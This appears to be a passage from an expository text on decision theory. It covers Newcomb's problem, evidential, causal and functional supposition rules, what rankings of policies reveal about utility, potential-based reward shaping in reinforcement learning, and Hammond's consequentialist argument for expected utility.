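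Multiplying the tails utilities by k has the same effect on the ranking of policies as raising the probability of tails from 1/2 to k/(k + 1). With k = 100, that is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. When you learn that the coin landed tails, the probability becomes 1, which corresponds to letting k grow without limit. So if you choose act by act after tails, you rank the two policies as if the heads branch had no weight.

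### What else changes when we suppose a policy

We calculated the value of 4,950 by assuming that Omega's prediction varies with your policy. Suppose instead that Omega has already made its prediction and you treat it as fixed. If the probability that it predicted payment is q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000q. Refusing is then better by 50 for any q, even before you know how the coin landed.

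To calculate P(z | π), we need a supposition rule, which determines the probabilities to use when we suppose a policy or an act. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman can take only a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time.

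Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe such problems using a hidden state h, which here is whether the closed box is full. Under the evidential rule, we condition on the act y, as if we had learned that she performs it:

P(z | y) = Σ P(z | h, y) P(h | y).

If she takes one box, the box is full with probability 0.99, so taking one box has an expected value of 990,000. If she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01, so taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

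Under the causal rule, we suppose that someone intervenes to bring the act about, which changes its effects but not its causes. The hidden state keeps the probability it had before:

P(z | do(y)) = Σ P(z | h, y) P(h).

If she starts by giving the box an even chance of being full, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. Taking both is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever probability she starts with.

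Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a functional rule. Under this rule, we suppose that her decision procedure gives a different output and change everything that depends on that procedure, including the results of other systems that run it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* gives the example of correctly predicting that a calculator will answer 76 when someone enters 34 + 42. You and the calculator both depend on the same function, addition. If the predictor runs her procedure and is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the functional rule assigns 990,000 to taking one box and 11,000 to taking both, as the evidential rule does.

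The evidential and functional rules disagree when an act is a sign of something that doesn't depend on the decision procedure. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, half of all people have a parasite that makes them fond of cats. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting a kitten adds 1 to utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. Petting the kitten raises the conditional probability of being infected from 0.5 to 0.8 but doesn't cause the infection.

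| Rule | One box | Both boxes | Pet the kitten | Leave the kitten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 990,000 | 11,000 | −7 | −2 |
| Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 | −4 | −5 |
| Functional | 990,000 | 11,000 | −4 | −5 |

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

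The causal rule also requires us to decide what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that we can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and treat it as chance in the environment, without changing the probability of anything the agent can observe. Moving it can change the causal values but never the evidential ones. They know of no general principle for deciding where the uncertainty belongs.

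### Supposing a policy with several steps

When an agent acts several times, the evidential rule can be extended in two ways. In the action-evidential version, the agent treats only its next action as evidence about what it will observe next. In the policy-evidential version, it also treats what it would do later as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal rule has only one natural extension, because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about earlier events. The probabilities for the next observation are therefore the same whether we intervene on the next action or on the whole policy.

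The difference appears when the woman in Newcomb's problem can look inside the closed box before she chooses. The predictor is still right 99 per cent of the time, and the box starts with an even chance of being full.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
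| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

In the action-evidential version, deciding to look is no evidence about the contents, and once she has looked, her choice can't tell her anything more. So "look, then take one box" is worth only half a million. In the policy-evidential version, the fact that she would take one box whatever she saw is already evidence that the box is full. (Two further policies, in which her choice depends on what she sees, are worth 500,500 in every version.)

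"Look, then take one box" ties for the highest policy-evidential value, but she wouldn't carry it out. After looking, she would prefer both boxes whether she saw the million (1,001,000 to 1,000,000) or an empty box (1,000 to 0). Everitt and colleagues exclude this policy because they require the agent's plan to be best at every step. In both evidential versions, she avoids looking. In the action-evidential version, she would give up as much as $489,000 to avoid it, because looking would lead her to take both boxes.

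### Zero and unit under each rule

Changing the zero or unit of utility doesn't affect the ranking under any of these rules. Our earlier proof required only that the probabilities for each policy add up to one, and they do under every rule. Conditioning on an act ensures this by dividing by the act's probability, which must be above zero, as Everitt and colleagues assume. An intervention removes the factor for how the act came about, and the remaining probabilities still add up to one. For Dai's first rule, McAllister explicitly requires M to add up to one for every input and output. In problems with several steps, Everitt and colleagues add up a utility for each step. Adding a constant to each of these utilities doesn't change the ranking, because all policies have the same number of steps.

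If we replace u with 2u + 5 in Newcomb's problem, the evidential values become 1,980,005 for one box and 22,005 for both boxes, and the causal values become 1,000,005 for one box and 1,002,005 for both. Each rule gives the same ranking as before, so we can't resolve the disagreement between them by changing the scale.

Adding a constant to every utility can change the ranking if the weights add up to different totals for different policies. Suppose someone mistakenly weights each outcome by the probability that she performs the act and gets that outcome, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will take one box. Taking one box then scores 99,000 and taking both scores 9,900. If she adds 1,000,000 to every utility, the scores become 199,000 and 909,900, which reverses the order.

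### Keeping to the policy or acting on what you know

Under Dai's revised rule, you should pay Omega after tails because paying is part of the best policy. By your own initial probabilities and utilities, that policy is worth 4,950 more than refusing. Someone might object that the payer who sees tails has simply lost a bet, but we can remove the luck from the case. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. You gain $9,900 for certain if you pay on both results, and nothing if you refuse on both.

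A person who has just seen the coin can still argue for refusing. Whether she gets the $10,000 depends on what she would have done on the other result, so by refusing now she keeps $100 and, on the causal rule, loses nothing. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem argue the same way. They can admit that people who take one box usually end up richer and still say that each of them left $1,000 behind.

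But someone who reasons like this has an incentive to commit herself in advance. Before Omega makes its prediction, she should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a contract that forces her to pay. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, a causal agent signs, because signing is worth 700,000 and not signing only 501,000. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it expects to take one box anyway. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a related question for several versions of updateless decision theory, namely when an artificial agent that maximizes expected utility will keep its properties over time.

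Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that a decision rule is not at fault if people who follow it do badly only when they can't bind themselves. They were defending standard decision theory against puzzles with infinitely many choices, in which making each choice on its merits leads to disaster. In one of our earlier examples, the agent gained at every step by waiting one more step, but lost by waiting forever. If they are right, someone who refuses Omega can say that she did badly only because she had no chance to sign a contract.

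Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replied that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it. He described "cohesive" versions of the evidential and causal theories, in which a person acts on the policy she would initially have wanted to bind herself to. A person can judge policies ex ante using either the evidential or the causal probabilities, so the choice of standpoint is separate from the choice of supposition rule.

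Avoiding regret seems to favour acting on what you know, at least in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He calls a version of this principle Desire Reflection. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states it informally: if something is desirable given every answer to some question, it is also desirable before you know the answer. Taking both boxes is better whether the closed box is full or empty, yet someone who follows evidential decision theory takes only the closed box. Arntzenius concludes that standard evidential decision theory violates the principle, but standard causal decision theory doesn't.

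In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz sketches a proof that a principle of this kind follows from a similar principle about beliefs, if a person expects to change her mind only by learning evidence. His version concerns how desirable a single option is, but the conflict in Newcomb's problem arises from comparing two. The value of taking one box is a weighted average of 1,000,000 and 0, and the value of taking both is a weighted average of 1,001,000 and 1,000. Each figure in the second pair is 1,000 higher than its counterpart in the first, but the evidential chooser gives the larger payoff a weight of 0.99 in the first average and only 0.01 in the second. So she can satisfy Schwarz's version and still foresee, when she takes one box, that she will wish she had taken both.

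The maxim doesn't settle Nesov's original case, because someone who adopts the policy of paying will regret it if the coin lands tails and be glad of it if it lands heads. The maxim seems to favour paying in the version where Omega asks on both results, because someone whose policy is to refuse on both knows that, however the coin lands, she will be $9,900 worse off than if her policy had been to pay on both.

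Critics of functional decision theory object mainly to cases where it requires an agent to do something plainly harmful. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. In his best-known example, a woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor that makes only one error in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. According to functional decision theory, she should take the left box even though she can see the bomb.

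Defenders reply that in this example we are judging a very good bet by the one case in a trillion trillion where it loses. If she is disposed to take the left box even when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly never see one, and she will save $100. Ex ante, this policy is better as long as burning to death is less than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. We need a common scale to check this, as we did in the mugging. Someone for whom death is worse than that can take the right box and still be judging ex ante. But MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on the odds. He can accept that the disposition is good to have and still deny that it makes sense to act on it once she can see the bomb.

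MacAskill also argues that the functional rule fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing is supposed to be a main reason for accepting the rule. For example, a predictor might rely on the woman's nationality, which doesn't depend on her decision procedure. Defenders can accept this and say that she should then take both boxes. A harder objection is that the rule's recommendation can change implausibly abruptly depending on whether a predictor counts as running her procedure or merely as tracking something correlated with it. It is not obvious where to draw that line, and Dai's rules face the same problem in specifying M.

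We might also ask whether these problems are fair tests. If a demon tortured everyone who reasoned correctly, correct reasoners would do badly, but that wouldn't show that they reasoned badly. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair to an updateless chooser if her payoff depends only on her behaviour, including what she would do on receiving other information. Omega meets this standard, but the demon doesn't. For a chooser who updates on what she has seen, the corresponding standard is that her payoff depends only on what she does given the information she actually received, so she can call the mugging unfair. Each side's definition of fairness suits its own view, so we can't use either to settle the dispute.

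Everitt and colleagues judge a decision procedure by whether it gets the most utility. They say the causal theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem and the evidential theory fails it in the kitten problem. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative is wrong too. He had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it.

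*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes reading this family of theories as being about commitment. On that reading, a person can consistently hold both that it is best to be committed to paying Omega and that someone who has made no commitment should keep her $100 after tails. Under Dai's revised rule, however, she should pay whether or not she has made a commitment.

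## What a ranking of policies reveals about utility

So far we have used a person's utilities to rank her policies. We can also use her ranking of the available policies to learn about her utilities. The uniqueness proof assumed that she ranks every lottery over outcomes, but her policies produce only some of those lotteries.

Suppose a patient can refuse a drug, with a result he knows in advance, or take it, with a thousand possible results. His utility function assigns a number to each of these 1,001 outcomes. From his ranking of the two policies, we can learn only whether the average utility of taking the drug is above or below the utility of refusing it. We would learn nothing more by asking him about random mixtures of the two policies, since he would prefer whichever mixture gives a higher probability to the policy he already prefers.

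### Pure policies and mixtures

The walker ranks "follow the forecast" first, then "never take", "always take" and "defy the forecast". If we assign 0 to a soaking, 10 to a dry walk and x to carrying the umbrella, the expected utilities of these policies are 0.4x + 5.4, 6.2, x and 0.6x + 0.8, in that order. These match her ranking whenever x is strictly between 2 and 6.2. Her ranking of the four pure policies is therefore compatible with an umbrella utility of 3 as well as the true value of 6.

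Ranking a longer list of pure policies would narrow the range of possible values for x, but usually not to a single value. Four policies, for example, can be ranked in at most 75 ways, counting ties, which is too few to distinguish the infinitely many values x can take.

If she also ranks mixtures of her policies, we can find x exactly. With x = 6, she is indifferent between "always take" and a mixed policy that follows "never take" with probability 8/9 and "defy the forecast" with probability 1/9, since 8/9 × 6.2 + 1/9 × 4.4 = 6. If x were 5, the mixture would be worth about 5.93 and she would prefer it. In general, a ranking of all mixtures fixes the expected utilities of the policies up to a choice of zero and unit, by the argument we used for lotteries over outcomes. We then have to work back from the policies to the outcomes, which isn't always possible.

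### From utilities of outcomes to utilities of policies

Let an outcome record everything the agent observes and does. Each utility function on outcomes gives a list of expected utilities, one for each policy. This list depends linearly on the utility function. Adding two utility functions adds their lists, and multiplying a utility function by a number multiplies its list by the same number.

Different utility functions can give the same list of policy values. Suppose an agent chooses between outcomes a and b if a fair coin lands heads, and has no choice to make if it lands tails. There are three outcomes but only two policies, with expected utilities ½u(a) + ½u(tails) and ½u(b) + ½u(tails). Adding 1 to u(a) and u(b) and subtracting 1 from u(tails) changes neither value.

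Not every list of expected utilities comes from a utility function. If the agent chooses among three actions after heads and between two after tails, it has six policies but only five outcomes, so all six expected utilities depend on just five numbers. The walker's expected utilities are restricted in a similar way. "Follow the forecast" and "defy the forecast" together contain the same four instructions as "always take" and "never take", so the two pairs must have the same total. Here 7.8 + 4.4 and 6 + 6.2 are both 12.2. Nobody who ranks policies by expected utility could value "follow the forecast" at 10, "always take" and "never take" at 6 each, and "defy the forecast" at 4, because the totals would be 14 and 12.

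We still have to remove the arbitrary zero and unit from these lists. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a post on LessWrong, calls a single assignment of numbers a utility function, and the set of all assignments equivalent to it a utility class. To get one representative of each class, we can subtract a list's average from each entry, so that the entries add up to zero, and then divide by the square root of the sum of their squares. Each list then becomes a point on a sphere, except for the constant lists, which represent indifference among the policies and all become a single extra point.

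The dimension of the sphere measures how much we can learn from a full ranking of mixtures. In the first coin problem, the sphere consists of two points, one for preferring a and one for preferring b. For the walker it is a circle, and in the problem with six policies it is an ordinary sphere, like the surface of a globe.

Knowing only which policy someone considers best tells us much less about her utility function than knowing her full ranking. For any pure policy she picks, some utility function makes it the only best one, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations they never reach. One such function assigns 1 to every outcome the policy could lead to and 0 to all others. The policy then has expected utility 1, and any policy that behaves differently in a situation it might reach has a lower expected utility.

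### Looking at one situation

The ranking of whole policies also determines how the agent ranks its options in a later situation. The walker gains the same 1.6 by taking the umbrella on "wet" mornings whatever she does on "dry" ones, because changing her instruction for "dry" changes the expected utility of both options by the same amount.

The same holds in longer problems if the agent has perfect recall. Among pure policies that can reach a situation, the probability of reaching it depends only on chance, because each policy takes every action on the way there with probability one. What the agent would do elsewhere therefore adds the same constant to the value of every continuation. If the agent's earlier behaviour is random, the probability of reaching the situation can also change, which multiplies the gaps between continuations by a positive number. Neither change affects the utility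 class, so each class for the whole problem gives a single class for the later situation. We can't recover the class for the whole problem from the classes for separate situations, because those classes don't determine a common scale.

### Changes that leave no trace

We can now say exactly what a ranking of policies and their mixtures leaves open. Two utility functions u and v give the same ranking if and only if

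v = au + w,

where a is positive and w is a function on outcomes with the same expected value under every available policy. A change to u that shifts every policy's expected utility by the same amount is undetectable, even if it changes some outcomes a great deal and others not at all. When every lottery is available, w has to be a constant, and we are back to the ordinary choice of zero and unit.

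*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a special case in which an agent chooses one action y in each situation x. If two reward functions rank all randomized policies alike, then r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x), where the constant b(x) can differ between situations. The proof relies on the fact that, under either function, the value of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of those policies' values. Any rule that converts values under r₂ into values under r₁ must therefore preserve weighted averages, which only a straight line does.

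Suppose the walker hates rain, even from under an umbrella, so that each rainy day lowers her utility by 100 units whatever she does. We must now treat carrying the umbrella in rain and carrying it in sunshine as different outcomes. But the expected utility of each policy falls by 0.38 × 100 = 38, so she ranks the policies as before. Her ranking therefore couldn't have confirmed our earlier assumption that she doesn't mind the weather. If she could move to a drier town, her choice would depend on how much she hates rain, because moving would change the probability of rain.

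If we add c to the utility of every outcome in which some state of the world holds, a policy's expected utility rises by c times the probability of that state under the policy. The ranking does not change if this probability is the same for every policy. Whether it is the same can depend on the supposition rule. The table shows this for Newcomb's problem, with 2,000,000 subtracted from the utility of every outcome in which the closed box is full. The causal figures assume an even chance that the box is full.

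| Rule | Utilities | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | original | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Evidential | 2,000,000 less if full | −990,000 | −9,000 |
| Causal | original | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Causal | 2,000,000 less if full | −500,000 | −499,000 |

On the evidential rule, taking one box makes it 99 per cent likely that the box is full, so the subtraction lowers the expected utility of taking one box by 1,980,000 and that of taking both by only 20,000. The chooser switches to taking both boxes. On the causal rule, her act doesn't affect the probability that the box is full, so both options lose the same amount and taking both boxes stays ahead by 1,000. We could therefore learn something about how much a chooser cares whether the box is full by watching her if she follows the evidential rule, but not if she follows the causal rule and acts after the prediction. A causal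 chooser who could commit herself beforehand would have to take the subtraction into account, because her commitment would affect what the predictor does.

### When utility depends on the state

The walker's hatred of rain lowered the utility of every outcome on a rainy day by the same amount. The state of the world can also change how much better one outcome is than another. For example, money may matter more to a farmer after a bad harvest than after a good one. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

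Suppose the farmer is indifferent between winning $100 if her harvest fails and winning $100 if it succeeds. On one account, she thinks the two results are equally likely and values the money equally in both. On another, she thinks failure has a probability of only 1/4 but values money three times as much if it happens. Let f and g be the utilities, measured on the first account, of what a bet pays if the harvest fails and if it succeeds. The bet is worth ½f + ½g on the first account and ¼ × 3f + ¾g on the second. The second value is always 1.5 times the first, so both accounts give the same ranking of bets on the harvest.

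The farmer's choices reveal only the product of a state's probability and the size of the utility gaps within that state. We could give failure any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and adjust the gaps to compensate, as we did when we rescaled the walker's utilities on "wet" mornings. Savage, Anscombe and Aumann ruled out such cases by assumption, but the farmer's bets can't show whether the assumption is true of her. To decide between the two accounts, we need other evidence, such as her statement of how likely a bad harvest is, or harvest records if we know she relies on them.

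### Rankings under every belief

A player in a game faces a similar problem, with her opponents' strategies in place of the weather. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea, 2025) assumes that we know how a player would rank her strategies under every possible belief about what the others will do, which is much more information than a single ranking. With such information, we could tell the farmer's two accounts apart by asking how she would bet if she thought failure had a probability of one half.

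Constants for each state remain undetectable, though. In Perea's first example, a man arguing with his friend Barbara can stay, leave quietly, or slam the door on his way out. If he stays, she will either shout at him or not.

| Strategy | Barbara would shout | Barbara wouldn't shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave and slam the door | 3 | 2 |
| Leave quietly | 5 | 4 |

If he leaves, he never finds out whether Barbara would have shouted, but the utilities of leaving differ between the two columns. We can remove the difference by adding 1 to every number in the second column, which doesn't change any ranking under any belief. Slamming the door is then worth 3 and leaving quietly is worth 5, whatever she would have done.

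If we replace the original 3 with a 6, he prefers to slam the door if he thinks Barbara would have shouted, and to leave quietly if he thinks she wouldn't. No utility function on what actually happens can represent these preferences, so we need outcomes that also record what she would have done.

### Preferences that no utility function fits

Perea distinguishes two ways in which a player might care only about outcomes, where an outcome is normally the complete sequence of actions that the players take. On the weaker definition, her ranking of two strategies depends only on the lottery over outcomes that each gives under her belief. On the stronger one, her ranking matches the expected values of some utility function on outcomes. The stronger definition implies the weaker one, and game theorists usually assume it when they write utilities at the end points of a game tree.

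He shows that the two can differ in a three-player game. Player 1 chooses a or b. After a, player 1 chooses c or d while player 2 simultaneously chooses e or f. At some points player 3 then chooses g or h without knowing exactly what the others have done. The table gives the outcome for each combination of strategies, with player 1's utility in brackets.

| Player 1 | e, g | f, g | e, h | f, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
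| a, then c | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| a, then d | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
| b | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

Player 1 meets the weaker definition, but only because it places no restriction on her in this game. It would restrict her only if two different beliefs gave the same pair of lotteries, which never happens here because the lotteries from any two of her strategies determine the probabilities of all four columns.

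But no utility function on outcomes fits her preferences. If she is sure of f and g, she is indifferent between z₇ and z₂, and if she is sure of f and h, she is indifferent between z₂ and z₈. So z₇ and z₈ would need the same utility. But if she is sure of e and g, she prefers z₇ to z₁, and if she is sure of e and h, she prefers z₁ to z₈. Adding constants to columns can't help, because each of these comparisons is within a single column.

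Perea explains the problem by treating the gap between two utilities in a column as the strength of a preference. The strength of preferring z₇ to z₈ should be the same whichever intermediate outcome we use to calculate it, but here it is 0 + 0 through z₂ and 1 + 1 through z₁. He calls preference intensities additive when such sums always agree.

A strategy is weakly dominated if another is at least as good under every belief and better under at least one. He proves that, if the player's ranking has an expected-utility representation and none of her strategies is weakly dominated, she meets the stronger definition exactly when her preference intensities are additive and she is indifferent between two strategies whenever she is sure they will lead to the same outcome. For the weaker definition, the intensities need to be additive only for each pair of strategies considered separately.

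Under the same assumptions, the two definitions are equivalent if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and both have perfect recall. The proof builds the utility function one column at a time. We keep the first column as it is, then add a constant to the next so that an outcome the two share gets the same number in both, and so on. This can fail only when two different routes lead to the same column and require different constants. In each of the three cases, the two routes together involve at most two strategies, so the weaker definition is enough to make the constants agree. Perea leaves open whether the definitions can coincide in other games, and whether the result still holds when some strategies are weakly dominated.

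Perea argues that assigning utilities to end points can therefore require a stronger assumption than that the player cares only about outcomes. Player 1's preferences are hard to see as reasonable, though, because no answer to a direct choice between z₇ and z₈ would fit both of her routes from one to the other. The game never offers her that choice, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require her to rank every pair of outcomes.

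### Changing the rewards at each step

In a Markov decision process, a policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ. Someone who trains an agent may want to add extra rewards to guide it without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. We pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′ we add

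γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run starting in s₀, the additions come to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …,

and everything after the first term cancels. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out, the value of every policy from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal as well.

Klassen illustrates the danger of other additions with a bicycle that loses 1 per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal, with no discounting. If we add 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 and a step back still loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it does better by repeating this forever than by arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998, in which a simulated bicycle rewarded for driving towards its goal rode in circles around its starting point. Using potentials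 of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the way solves the problem because each step back now subtracts 3 as well. Going forward and back then loses 2, as it did originally.

Adding a constant c to every reward is safe if the process never ends and γ is below 1, because it is the same as using a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. It was not safe in our earlier example of a short and a long route, because the long route included the constant twice.

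Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward can make a bad policy look best unless we know more about the process. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this result relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that later work has weakened that assumption.

Preserving the best policy is easier than preserving the whole ranking. If three actions have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, swapping the last two rewards changes the ranking but not which action is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given process. We can choose any new value for each state, and then any rewards that make the originally optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short.

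*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two reward functions rank all policies, including random ones, in the same way exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. We can multiply all rewards by a positive number, add a potential-based reward, or change how the reward for an action depends on the next state while keeping its average the same. For example, an action that leads to a win or a loss with equal probability might earn 10 for a win and 0 for a loss, or 0 for a win and 10 for a loss. Both average 5, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's value.

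The proof uses a map much like the one from utilities of outcomes to utilities of policies. For each policy, we count how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the average rewards, so it is linear in the rewards. With two states and two actions, there are four average rewards. Changing the potentials of the two states changes these rewards along two dimensions without changing the ranking of policies. The other two dimensions become a circle once we ignore the unit, as they did for the walker.

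Comparing lotteries over whole histories would reveal more than ranking policies. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons reveal whether the 10 has been switched from the win to the loss. They also reveal whether a potential differs between possible starting states. A ranking of policies doesn't reveal this, because no policy affects where the agent starts.

Because of these undetectable changes, comparing reward functions number by number is misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces very different numbers but the same ranking. Tiny rewards and their negatives are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes distance measures that remove all three kinds of undetectable difference before comparing reward functions.

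Sometimes we can measure how much better one policy is than another without knowing the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers agents that choose actions at random but favour better ones. In a single choice, an action's probability is assumed to be proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If such an agent picks A about 73 per cent of the time and B about 27 per cent, the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1, so A's reward is 1 higher. This assumed formula provides the unit, which a ranking alone could not. The method also works over many steps, because the logarithms then differ from the true rewards only by a potential-based term, which cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.

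A difference that has no effect on the ranking can start to matter when the available policies change. Suppose the chance of a win in our example rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The action is then worth 9 if the reward of 10 comes with a win and 1 if it comes with a loss, but we could not have learned which from any ranking of policies under the old odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function, there is another that ranks policies identically in the original process but gives whatever average rewards we like to every action whose transition probabilities have changed.

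## Must policies be ranked by expected utility?

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that has been a problem for expected-utility theory ever since. In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second.

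No utility function on sums of money fits both answers. If $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility x, then the first answer requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be below 1.1. The second requires 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

We can describe both choices using a hundred tickets. Eighty-nine of them pay $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, whatever she chooses. If she draws one of the other eleven, she gets either $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, depending on her choice. Independence requires her to choose the same way in both problems, because they differ only in what the eighty-nine tickets pay.

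Someone who gives Allais's answers may reply that independence is wrong. To persuade her, we need an argument that doesn't assume independence. The economist Peter Hammond published one in 1988, based on how a person's choices in different decision trees should relate to each other.

### Consistency across decision trees

Hammond studies a behaviour rule that names one or more acceptable actions at every choice point of every decision tree. The trees also contain chance points with known probabilities, and points that reveal something about the state of the world, to which he attaches no probabilities. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sets out the premises in a summary that Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond reportedly called very good.

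The first premise, consequentialism, is that if two trees make the same lotteries over outcomes available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes Hammond's remark that valuing acts by their consequences is "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" of the field. The second premise, consistency, is that at any choice point the person does what she would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. The third is that the rule for acceptable behaviour covers every finite tree we can build from the given outcomes.

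Independence follows from a small decision tree. She gets lottery C with probability 1 − p and a choice between A and B with probability p. Consistency requires her to make that choice as she would if she were simply offered A or B. Her two policies for the whole tree give pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C, so consequentialism requires her to choose as she would between those two mixtures. Her preference between A and B must therefore match her preference between the mixtures.

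Every branch of the tree must have positive probability. If p were zero, both policies would give C, so both would be acceptable, and consistency would require her to be indifferent between any A and any B.

A similar tree rules out cycles. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and finds one of them, say tea, acceptable when offered all three. We can offer him coffee now or a later choice between tea and juice. The same three drinks are available, so he should be able to end up with tea. But at the later choice he would reject tea for juice. We can build a similar tree for whichever drink he accepts.

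These premises don't yet give a utility function. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) has an example that we can adapt to the walker. Suppose she always picks the lottery with the lowest chance of a soaking, and considers her chance of a dry walk without the umbrella only to break ties. She behaves consistently in every tree, but she violates continuity, so no single utility function represents her preferences. We would need two functions, one to rank the lotteries and another to break ties. Hammond excludes such preferences by adding continuity, and expected utility then follows.

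### One utility function for every event

The argument so far gives the decision-maker an expected-utility ranking for each event, meaning each set of states that she might learn she is in. The farmer from the last section has one ranking if her harvest fails and another if it succeeds. Each ranking has a utility function, but the argument doesn't yet require the two functions to be the same.

Hammond shows exactly what the premises provide, as long as each state has at least three outcomes that she ranks strictly one above another. There is a number v(s, y) for each outcome y in each state s, and she ranks plans by

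Σ λₛ(y) v(s, y),

where λₛ(y) is the probability that the plan gives y if the state is s, and the sum runs over states and outcomes. The states have no separate probabilities in this formula, because v already includes them. We can multiply all the numbers by one positive constant and add a different constant for each state, but we can't change the unit in one state alone. That is enough to rank policies whenever the policy doesn't affect the state.

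Hammond assumes state independence to split v into probabilities and a single utility function u. The general form of this assumption requires a single ranking of lotteries over all the outcomes that agrees with the decision maker's ranking within each state. Then v(s, y) = a(s)u(y) + b(s), and the probability of state s is a(s) divided by the sum of a over all states.

The farmer's bets on her harvest fitted two accounts. In the first, money is worth the same to her in both states, and in the second it isn't. Her rankings within each state are the same in both accounts, so she meets Hammond's condition either way. The theorem gives the first account because it uses a single utility function, although her choices don't rule out the second.

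### Regrettable consequences

Hammond's 2022 paper restates the argument in terms of regret. He begins with an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trivial. The man then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

Hammond calls a consequence regrettable if it results from a mistake like this one, which the person could have recognized in advance. Bad luck after a sensible gamble doesn't count, and neither does the unpleasant feeling of regret, which belongs in the description of the outcome. He assumes that any finite set of available lotteries contains at least one that is not regrettable. A family of preferences is "prerational" if some behaviour rule leads, from every point in every tree, to exactly those lotteries that are still available and not regrettable.

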